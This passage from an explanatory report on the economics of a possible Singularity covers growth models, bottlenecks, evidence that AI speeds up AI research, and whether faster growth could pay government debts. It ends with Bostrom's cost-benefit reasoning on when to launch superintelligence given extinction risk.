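Nor does an explosion always require machines to do everything. If machines and people can stand in for each other fairly well, output can still become infinite in finite time when machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, provided that technology raises output strongly enough. (A step in the published proof is wrong. Charles Jones has marked the error in an online copy, and credits the economist Phil Trammell with a correct proof.)

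### Bottlenecks

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, nine for work that a computer could do and one for clinical trials. If AI makes the computer work instantaneous but the trials take as long as before, development takes one year. That is ten times faster, and no further improvement in AI can speed it up more. Even getting near that limit is hard. If AI does the nine years' work ten times faster rather than instantly, development takes 1.9 years, which is only about five times faster.

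An economy behaves like the drug project when some essential tasks have no substitute. Growth then depends, according to Aghion, Jones and Jones, on "what is essential but hard to improve". They point out that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics have kept the gains in power stations modest. Economic growth has not accelerated over that time. Nor would it accelerate if a superintelligence made some tasks effectively free but could do little about the rest.

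Charles Jones calls these slow tasks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, with the weak links slowing the acceleration.

The tenfold limit holds only if the slow tenth of the work stays as slow as before. That work might speed up, because people can move to it when machines take over the other tasks. In one of Aghion, Jones and Jones's models, a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number working on each task grows exponentially. In a clinical trial, for example, more staff could recruit patients faster but could not shorten the time patients take to recover.

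Research may hit a bottleneck even if machines do all of it. The best ideas in a field may already be taken, as in an overfished pond, and then even better researchers, human or machine, will find less. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that AI "would not change what is in the pond", though they allow that it could help with a related problem. Scientists must learn a growing amount before they reach the frontier, and a machine could absorb much more of it than a person could.

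Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find most arguments of this sort too vague to rule out explosive growth, which they define as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. They think the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100 are about even. They also think critics who say that land or energy will limit growth should specify the rate at which this happens, which few do.

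Their simplest calculation leaves out new ideas. A company could buy AI workers, though it cannot manufacture human ones. The calculation puts the cost of an AI worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of the brain's computing rate and the price of chips. If each AI worker is as productive as the average American worker, an economy that invests a fifth of its output will grow by at least 30% a year, because the workers it builds help to pay for more. Western countries have often saved a fifth of their output.

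The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which covers computing and electricity and assumes software as efficient as the brain. By the same formula, an economy with machine workers that cost $30,000 each would have to invest about a third of its output, and at $150,000 each it would have to invest all of it.

Erdil and Besiroglu then add research, using an estimate that ideas in the American economy are getting harder to find. They still get accelerating growth as long as doubling the stock of machines, including machine workers, raises output by about 60% or more, because the economy can keep adding researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. So evidence that human research is getting harder does not by itself show that e would be negative once machines do the research.

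Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects a far smaller gain. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI cut the cost of 5% of the economy's work by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%. Using estimates from existing studies of how people use AI, he calculates that total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, would rise by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his corresponding estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6% over the decade, around a twentieth of what one year of explosive growth would add.

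These forecasts assume different kinds of AI. Acemoglu estimates the savings from tools like those of 2024 on tasks that people already do, and his calculation leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the effects of AI that can replace people in most or all tasks. A finance minister could consistently believe both forecasts, expecting very little from present systems and a great deal from their successors. The weak-link argument applies to the years in between, when machines can do most of the work but not all of it. During those years, anyone who wanted to hasten the Singularity through growth would do better to spend money on the slowest essential step than on speeding up the fast ones.

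### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed checking economic data for signs that explosive growth was approaching, and concluded that it was not near. He mainly argued that rapid progress in computing matters to the whole economy only if information can replace other goods and inputs. People still need food, and factories need labour, energy and raw materials as well as data.

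Nordhaus (2017), the revised version and the source of the results below, illustrates his reasoning with a simulation. It assumes that the labour force stays constant, that capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and that capital replaces labour fairly easily. For decades growth changes little, but capital's share of income slowly rises until the economy is mostly information capital producing more information capital. After about 70 years, growth explodes. Workers' share of output shrinks towards zero, but output grows so fast that their wages also rise rapidly.

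He first checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards products whose prices were falling quickly. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers had shifted slightly away from such products, which reduced growth by about 0.1% a year. This was a mild sign of stagnation, though he noted that even a shift towards them could not have made growth truly explode.

Nordhaus then ran six tests on production. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats three of them every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. The lab uses five measures for those tests and adds seven more, such as interest rates and electricity generation. The table shows his results beside the lab's ratings of 1 July 2026.

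| Sign of an approaching explosion | Nordhaus, United States | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous: on the borderline | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive: but on trend it reaches 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
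| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Dropped, because an explosion might lower the ratio |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Positive: but it is more than a century from dominating | One measure strong, two mild |
| Official statistics are hiding fast productivity growth | Negative: no broad speed-up in industries that use computers | Dropped for lack of regular estimates |

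In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a Singularity, when capital's share of income reaches about 80%, so he used that share as a marker. Based on the two positive tests, he estimated that the Singularity was a century or more away.

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its twelve measures, it rates two as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral. The neutral measures include growth in output and in both measures of productivity, where people would feel an explosion. Another is the share of spending on electronics that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers, across the whole supply chain. That share would approach 100% if machines were building machines without people, but it is flat or falling slightly.

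A rating of "strong evidence" means less than it suggests. The lab compares each measure with what it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010, so a measure that keeps rising as it did before 2010 can earn the top rating. Both measures rated strong continue old trends. Capital's share of income was already rising when Nordhaus looked at it, and he did not know why.

The tests have a more basic weakness as a guide to policy. In the example with e = 0.5, growth takes fifty years to rise from 2% to 4%, which a statistician could easily attribute to good luck. If the feedback starts inside a few AI companies, national statistics will record it only after those companies' products have changed how other firms work. Negative results are therefore strong evidence against an explosion already under way, but only weak evidence against one that starts in ten years.

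### Kurzweil's growth rate

Enough time has passed to check one of Kurzweil's claims about growth. In the January 2001 version of his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns", he wrote that the American economy could safely grow faster than the 3.5% a year that policymakers then treated as the limit. He expected recessions to become shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to "continue at a double exponential rate".

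The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) compares Kurzweil's growth forecast with what happened. Between 2002 and 2024, American growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble inflated, and in 2021, as the country recovered from the pandemic. The recession that began in 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprintings and has made few numerical forecasts of growth since.

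In 2024 Kurzweil argued that GDP misses most of what computers give people. MIT's purchase of a mainframe in 1963 added $3.1 million to GDP, whereas a phone with hundreds of thousands of times its power adds a few hundred dollars. He also valued the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at $287 billion, far more than the company earned from them. Free services are surely worth something, but the Foundation for American Innovation suggests a simpler explanation for the missing growth: people benefit less from each further tenfold improvement in computing power. Kurzweil's defence also weakens the economic case for his goal, because a government cannot tax benefits that nobody pays for or use them to service public debt.

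Elon Musk's forecast is bolder and will be easier to check. He predicted growth of at least 10% a year within 12 to 18 months, and possibly 100% within about five years. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a standard textbook model to growth since late 2020 and found that even one quarter at an annual rate of 10% would fall well outside the model's 99% prediction range, though one at 5% would not. Governments should therefore not treat a good quarter, or even several at 4%, as strong evidence that growth has entered a new regime.

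### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If an explosion is coming, the first signs should appear in AI research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback there is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing power. For algorithms, their condition is that a 1% improvement in the existing stock raises the rate of new improvement by more than 1%, which is equivalent to e being above zero.

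The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the quality of AI models by combining results from many tests. On past trends, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so it has taken about three times the effort to get three times the efficiency. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 7 points make research about three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

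The best available estimate is that engineers' productivity rises about 9% for each point a model gains. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

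Both numbers are shaky. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and people's time is only one of the inputs to research, so the true return may be well below 9%. If staff were only twice as productive, it would be about 4%. But the threshold may be too high as well. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times. If one puts that figure into their formula and changes nothing else, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. In a METR note from July 2026, two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. (METR is a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.)

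The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's tests on decisions that come up in AI research, its Mythos Preview model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are the companies' own, and OpenAI's measures the computing power used rather than the resulting benefit to research.

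Even a self-sustaining loop could stall. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, and several AI researchers have remarked that such agents so far take only the low-hanging fruit. Bottlenecks also limit progress inside a laboratory, as they do in the wider economy. If training a model takes two processes and AI speeds up only one of them, progress comes in a spurt and then slows to the pace of the other. Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they show their value, in which case even very capable automated researchers would have to wait for chips.

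The acceleration might also stay within AI research. Systems could become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code or proving theorems, but remain mediocre at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A country could then achieve something close to Good's loop, the easiest version of the Singularity for a state to aim at, with little effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might spill over, for instance if an AI optimising for benchmarks found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

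In a second loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues say this is plainly happening already, but they leave it out of the 15% calculation. Including it would lower the threshold, although chips and power stations take longer to build than software takes to write.

### Recent productivity and the outlook to 2050

Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. The estimate followed a revision to official figures that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Output had kept growing at a healthy rate, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson took this as a sign that years of investment in AI were starting to pay off.

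One year of strong productivity growth is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because productivity also jumps when companies stop hiring for unrelated reasons. Brynjolfsson's Stanford lab, which reruns Nordhaus's tests, found in July that labour productivity growth had not broken from recent levels. It is also unclear whether people use AI enough to explain the jump. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites a survey in which 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only about 13% of working-age adults used it every day.

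Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. A working paper for the Anthropic Institute by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) sets out three scenarios for 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15% a year. That is faster than rich countries are used to, but it is half the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, and it is below Nordhaus's 20%.

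In June 2025, Wynne and Derr published a chart of American GDP per head from 1870 to 2050, with four lines for the future. One continues the historical trend. Another shows the result if AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. A third shoots upwards, showing a benign singularity in which machines can produce everything and scarcity ends. The fourth falls to zero, showing a scenario in which machines wipe out humanity.

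The chart has circulated widely. Moneywise reports that Jack Clark shared it and that a Deutsche Bank strategist based a client note on it. Its two extreme lines are hypothetical, and Wynne and Derr say little empirical evidence supports putting much weight on either. Their article gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve. A reader who takes both lines seriously needs a way to weigh great wealth against extinction, which growth figures cannot provide.

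Wynne and Derr consider the 0.3-point line more reasonable. On that line, GDP per head is about 3% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and a few thousand dollars higher by 2050. The figure is the lowest in a range published by economists at Goldman Sachs. Their middle estimate, 1.5 points a year, would leave GDP per head about 16% higher after a decade, and their highest, 3.0 points, about 33% higher. Even the highest would be a large gain that a government could pursue through ordinary growth policy, without expecting a Singularity.

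## Whether faster growth would pay a government's debts

Governments of rich countries have promised pensions, health care and interest payments that their taxes do not fully cover. Some writers argue that governments can keep these promises only if their economies grow very fast. If these writers are right, even a cautious finance minister with no interest in enhanced minds has a fiscal reason to want the Singularity soon.

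### Promises that depend on growth

The investor Peter Thiel made this argument in a 2009 talk called "Macroeconomics and Singularity". According to a live account in the journal The New Atlantis, he read the audience a list of worries about the Singularity and asked for a show of hands. About 10% feared that robots would kill people, about 30% feared runaway biotechnology, and another 30% or so, amid laughter and applause, feared that the Singularity would take too long. Thiel thought such a delay might be the most dangerous scenario.

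Thiel reasoned that borrowers rely on future income to repay their loans, and that most can repay when the whole economy grows each year. He recalled that Americans had once expected soaring wages and short working weeks, but said that real wages had stagnated since 1973. He therefore regarded the financial crisis of the time as a crisis of technology, because growth had fallen short of what people had borrowed against it. He thought that society now had to keep growing to stay stable, and that global stability depended on a "Good Singularity".

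The account compared this to a poker player who wants a pair of threes to beat a flush because he has already promised his winnings to the landlord. The comparison is fair to anyone who treats a need for growth as evidence that growth will come, but Thiel was mainly arguing that people should try harder to produce it. A country can also reduce what it has promised to pay, so his argument favours the Singularity only if doing that is harder than bringing about a technological revolution. He saw no role for government in innovation, so he supported premise 2 but rejected the state's part in premise 3.

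The economist Arnold Kling had already set out both options in a 2003 table, which he reprinted in an Econlib post (2010). He asked whether computing would keep improving at the pace of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and whether Congress would reform Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The Foundation for American Innovation adapts his questions to AGI and to entitlements in general, the benefits that the law promises to everyone who qualifies.

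| | AGI arrives | AGI does not arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Government cuts entitlements | Capitalist Utopia | Low Gear |
| Government leaves entitlements alone | Affordable Welfare State | Economic Implosion |

In the "Capitalist Utopia", people earn so much that they can save for their own old age and medical care. In the "Affordable Welfare State", the country is rich enough to pay for everything it promised. "Low Gear" means slow growth with solvent public finances, and "Economic Implosion" means slow growth with promises that nobody can pay for.

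A government has to decide whether to cut benefits before it knows whether AGI will arrive. If it cuts them and AGI arrives, pensioners will have gone without money the country could have afforded. If it leaves them alone and AGI does not arrive, the public finances collapse. Kling thought the second mistake was worse. In Econlib (2003), he called reform the safest course in case the technology optimists were wrong, though he allowed that scientific progress might solve the problem anyway.

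Two years later, in *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) worked out what the optimists' view implied. If Kurzweil was right that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth of 3.5% a year would rise to 7% and then 14%. Output per person would be more than seven times as high by 2025, and the national debt would look trivial by 2040. Kling set a lower threshold for success, saying the economy would have outgrown Medicare if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's figures, it was about 1.6 times the 2005 level.

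Kling lost confidence well before 2025. In Econlib (2009) he gave "technology to the rescue" a 20% chance of keeping American debt under control, though he said that on other days he might have put it at 50%. He gave 25% each to ordinary tax and spending changes and to a one-off tax on wealth. By 2010 he thought the Singularity "definitely behind schedule" and feared that a government short of money would tax savings so heavily that investment would dry up, and innovation with it. In that case the rows and columns of his table are not independent, because leaving the debt alone makes it less likely that technology will bring the growth needed to pay it. Even a government devoted to the Singularity would then have reason to put its finances in order first.

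Elon Musk said "we are 1,000% going to go bankrupt as a country" without AI and robots, Fortune (2026) reported. He described his work on cutting federal spending as a way to buy time until they arrived. Pringle (2026) compared his claim with the work of budget economists in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix*, when the federal debt stood at $39.5 trillion. Musk's position leaves out "Low Gear", in which a country without AGI stays solvent by taxing more or promising less.

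### The debt equation

Economists usually measure a government's debt against its country's GDP, because a larger economy can support a larger debt. This debt ratio changes from year to year as follows:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

The primary deficit is government spending other than interest, minus revenue, as a share of GDP. Interest adds to the debt, and growth reduces the debt relative to GDP. The interest rate and the growth rate must either both include inflation or both exclude it.

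Suppose a government has debt equal to 100% of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 3% of GDP every year. These figures are close to those of the United States. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, puts projected primary deficits there at roughly 3% of GDP indefinitely. The table shows the debt ratio after ten years.

| Growth rate | Interest rate | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
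| 4% | 4% | 130 |
| 10% | 4% | 81 |
| 10% | 7% | 102 |
| 10% | 10% | 130 |
| 4% | 7% | 167 |

When the growth rate equals the interest rate, their effects cancel out and the debt ratio rises by the 3% deficit each year. At 10% growth and 4% interest, the ratio falls even though the government never balances its budget. If those rates lasted, the ratio would eventually settle at 55%.

Growth much slower than explosive growth would hold the debt at 100% of GDP. With interest at 4%, growth of about 7.2% is enough, or roughly 5% after 2% inflation. That is still far above recent American growth. If Thiel's argument works, it supports growth of about this rate, but it gives no reason to prefer a Singularity to any other way of achieving it.

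In the podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered, Musk predicted that AI and robots would increase the supply of goods faster than governments could increase the supply of money, so prices would fall. Falling prices would be a further difficulty, because the government owes a fixed number of dollars. If output grows by 10% and prices fall by 6%, GDP in dollars grows by only 3.4%, and the debt ratio rises slightly faster than in the first row of the table. A central bank could probably prevent this by creating more money, but then prices would not fall as Musk predicted.

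### Why interest rates might rise too

The best result in the table depends on lenders continuing to accept 4% interest while the economy grows at 10%, and they may not. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. Companies will also want to borrow, to build data centres and power stations. Less saving and more borrowing raise interest rates.

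A standard textbook model expresses the savers' side of this as

interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person

Here γ (gamma) measures how much people dislike consuming a lot in some years and little in others. If γ is 1, six extra points of growth add six points to the interest rate, which brings the debt from the 81% in the table back up to 130%. If γ is 2, they add twelve points, and the debt reaches about 209% of GDP. These figures overstate how quickly higher rates would add to the debt, because a government that has borrowed for thirty years at a fixed rate keeps paying the old rate until the bond matures.

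Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the effect for a much milder boom. They draw on work by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, which expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. If AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, the debt ratio after thirty years is 39 points lower than it would otherwise be. It would be about 51 points lower if interest rates did not respond, so higher rates cancel roughly a quarter of the gain. Dynan and colleagues caution that rates could rise by less or more than this. Foreign investors might put money into a booming America and hold rates down, while heavy spending on computers and energy might push them up further.

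Interest rates also depend on what lenders expect, and lenders can be wrong. If they expect the Singularity and it comes late, the government pays higher rates without getting the growth, as in the last row of the table. This version of Thiel's slow Singularity should worry a treasury most. A government could even cause it by announcing the Singularity as its guiding goal and convincing lenders too early.

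### Whether the promises would grow as well

Growth changes the primary deficit, which the equation treats as given, and most of the benefit that Dynan and colleagues find comes from this change. Of the 39 points, 30 come from government spending falling relative to GDP and only 2 from revenue rising relative to GDP. The remaining 7 are the net effect of a larger economy and higher interest rates on the existing debt.

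Spending falls behind partly because of how the United States calculates pensions. A new retiree's Social Security pension reflects wage growth during her career, but after she retires it rises only with prices. If wages grow 8% a year faster than prices, a pension that starts at 40% of the average wage is worth about 19% of it ten years later. The pension still buys as much as before, but it has fallen far behind what workers earn, and this improves the budget.

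Voters may not accept that. Dynan and colleagues point out that federal revenue and several large categories of spending have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, because politicians have kept adjusting the rules. If politicians continue to do so, they conclude, the fiscal improvement may be "at least partly illusory". Whether growth would let a country keep its promises therefore depends on what people think it promised. Growth makes it easier to provide a fixed basket of goods, but it helps much less with a promise that the old will share in the country's prosperity.

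A richer country could afford higher taxes, but Americans have shown little willingness to pay them even as their incomes have risen. After ten years of 10% growth, output would be about 2.6 times as large, and a tax rise worth 3% of GDP would close the primary deficit and still leave most people far better off than before. Yet the median American's inflation-adjusted income has risen by more than 50% in half a century, and Dynan and colleagues find little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits. Incomes that doubled in a decade might change people's minds, though nobody has seen that happen in a rich country.

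*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) includes longer lives among the costs of an AI boom, because better medicine keeps more people alive to draw pensions. The paper's model covers ten years and modest changes in mortality. Kurzweil hopes for far larger falls in mortality, and a state that pays a pension from 67 until death could not keep its present rules if death became rare. It would have to raise the retirement age repeatedly or find revenue that does not depend on people working.

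### What a treasury could tax

Kurzweil defends his growth record by arguing that GDP misses most of the benefit people get from computers. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that this argument undermines Kling's "Affordable Welfare State". If AGI's benefits also arrive as free or very cheap goods, people could live much better while the treasury collects little more than it does now. Anyone who expects AGI to pay the debt has to show that the technology will keep improving and that people will pay for what it produces, in transactions a government can tax.

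The Foundation adds the possibility of a "leisure shock", in which AI makes entertainment so good that people choose to work less. It cites research suggesting that better video games have already had this effect on young men. People would enjoy the extra leisure but pay less income tax. Companies could turn some of the free benefit into revenue by using personal data to charge each customer the most he will pay, which would help the treasury at the customers' expense.

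Cheap goods would save governments money too. If AI made diagnosis nearly free, public health insurance could cost less. Pringle gives Medicare's expected cost in 2026 as $674 billion and that of Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, as $472 billion, so even a small percentage saving would be worth billions of dollars. But cheap diagnosis may also lead hospitals to find more illness to treat, which could offset some of the savings.

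Even when growth appears in GDP, the tax it brings in depends on who receives the income. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues point out in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most members of the OECD, a club of mainly rich countries, tax wages considerably more heavily than income from capital. If machines replace workers, income shifts from wages to capital and is taxed less. Suppose a country taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%, and wages make up 60% of GDP. Its revenue is 21% of GDP. If the economy then grows by 10% while wages fall to 40% of GDP, the government collects slightly less money than before.

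Dynan and colleagues find a large effect of this kind. In one of their scenarios, AI adds a full percentage point to annual productivity growth, and GDP ends up 35% higher after thirty years. If well-off workers and owners of capital share the extra income, the debt ratio is 94 points lower than the CBO projects, and lower than it is today. If all of it goes to owners of capital, the ratio is only 49 points lower, which is no better than in a scenario with half the extra growth where labour gets its usual share. They assume the extra capital income is taxed at 15%, after allowing for deferral and evasion, against an average of 25.9% for the best-off fifth of households. The 15% involves a good deal of guesswork, including an assumption that half the income comes from new investments, which the law taxes very lightly.

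The think tank ITIF (2026) considers a large fall in the wage share highly unlikely, because displaced workers have found other jobs in previous waves of automation. That may well be right for the next few years. The argument is harder to rely on if AGI can also do the new jobs, as people who expect the Singularity to pay the debt generally think it will.

Governments can change what they tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider taxes on robots and computing power, as well as sovereign wealth funds, through which the public would own part of the capital. They compare taxing autonomous AGI to harvesting a growing stock, where the right tax rate depends on how much people value the future against the present, because whatever is taken now can no longer grow. A government that wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible would leave AI profits untaxed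 so they could be reinvested, which would delay the public revenue that was a reason for pursuing faster growth.

### What budget forecasters expect

Economists who combine these effects find that AI would reduce the deficit but not eliminate it. Harris and colleagues model a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity. If it had the same effects as earlier ones, it would cut the annual American deficit from roughly 6% of GDP to 2%. Longer lives, support for displaced workers, lower taxes on capital income, higher interest rates and a military AI race could together cancel more than half of that improvement.

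The Budget Lab at Yale University reaches a similar view. Its report *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) estimates that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, in a scenario where GDP grows by 3.3% a year and the wage share falls. The CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). The lab's earlier modelling gave more favourable results. In its best case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, the debt levels off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). But the lab warned that the cost of helping displaced workers could undo this gain, according to Angelo's *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (2026).

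Official forecasters disagree about how much growth to expect. The CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector over the coming decade. Even with this boost, it projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

The Trump administration assumes annual growth of 3% after inflation, while other forecasters assume about 2%. *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, says AI appears to be a significant part of the reason for the higher figure. The administration projects that this growth, together with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, will halve the deficit over ten years. It therefore expects interest rates to fall as growth speeds up, whereas the CBO expects faster growth to raise them. In the ten-year example, one extra percentage point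 of growth lowers the final debt from 130% of GDP to about 120% if interest stays at 4%. If interest also rises by a point, the debt still ends at 130%.

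## What delay would cost and what haste would risk

Deaths are a stronger reason than public debt to hurry towards the Singularity. If the Singularity ended ageing, disease and poverty, each year's delay would mean another year of deaths from them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that 150,000 people died every day. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see the Singularity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the daily figure at 170,000, or about 62 million a year, slightly more than the population of Italy.

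These deaths are the main loss from each year that a beneficial technology is delayed. Most deaths today are from age-related illness or other medical causes, so a Singularity that made everyone rich but left their bodies as they are would save far fewer lives. Good's machine would save nobody until it also worked on biology. The argument therefore depends on something close to Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, in which people live long lives.

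A failed attempt could kill everyone, about 8.2 billion people. How much of that risk is worth taking to avoid a year's deaths depends heavily on whether we count people who do not exist yet.

### If future generations count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss from delay if potential people count morally. An advanced civilisation could spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to contain about 10 trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. If the people were simulations on star-powered computers, the figure would be about 10^29 lives a second.

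Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should focus on minimising existential risk rather than on hurrying to colonise space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of colonisation by years or decades. Over a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years. On Bostrom's account, even a tiny effect on the chance of colonisation outweighs any effect on its date.

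A government that accepted this argument would care a great deal about whether the Singularity went well and very little about whether it came in 2045 or 2245. But it would not abandon the Singularity forever, because never developing the technology might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The argument is compatible with the Singularitarians' rejection of relinquishment, but it contradicts Yudkowsky's early view that the Singularity should come as fast as possible, unless the fastest course is also the safest.

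The argument assumes that creating a happy person is as good as keeping one alive, and that a life in a million years counts for about as much as a life now. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if both assumptions are weakened somewhat. But few governments reason this way about anything else, and many people distrust the calculation because stakes this large would override almost every other public aim.

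### If only people alive now count

In the same paper, Bostrom considered people who reject the first assumption and care only about those who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today would live to enjoy the new technology, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life. Bostrom called that a large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty and disease. If some people alive today might live to enjoy the technology, speed matters much more, because they have to stay alive until it arrives. He thought it overconfident to put the chance that some will below about 1%. Someone who cares only about these people has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

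The simplest way to do so is to count deaths. About 0.75% of people die each year (62 million out of 8.2 billion). Suppose that a successful Singularity would save all of them and that a failed one would kill everyone. A year's delay then pays when

fall in the chance of universal death > 0.75% × chance of success after the delay

If success is very likely, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to make up for the deaths that occur during it. Cutting the risk from 3% to 2% would be enough, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% would not. When success is less likely, a smaller cut is enough, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a risk of around 50%, the delay has to cut the risk by only 0.4 points.

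The calculation leaves out several things that favour waiting. It gives no weight to later generations. It assumes that success would prevent every death, and if success prevented only half, the threshold would halve. It also omits failures that would leave people alive but badly off, such as a permanent dictatorship, which another year's work might prevent. It counts all deaths equally, although the people who die in an ordinary year are mostly old and a catastrophe would also kill children. That matters less if success would give everyone centuries of life, since a 90-year-old would then lose about as much by dying as a child would.

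Other omitted factors favour haste. People who survive the wait may spend it poor or ill, and a war or an engineered pandemic could kill many who would otherwise have survived. Even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would move the whole rollout back by a year and cause about as many deaths as it would if the rollout were immediate.

### Bostrom on the best time to launch

Bostrom extends this reasoning in a 2026 paper, where he compares the choice to build superintelligence to that of a heart patient who will die without an operation but may die during it. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation, and whether to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe.

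He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. People now have an average of about 40 years left to live. If medicine kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of universal death is below

1 − 40/1,400 = 97%

At a risk just under 97%, almost certainly everyone dies, but a small chance of extremely long lives keeps the average lifespan from falling. Few people would choose this for themselves. Bostrom himself observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The 97% threshold also depends on how much medicine would extend life, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

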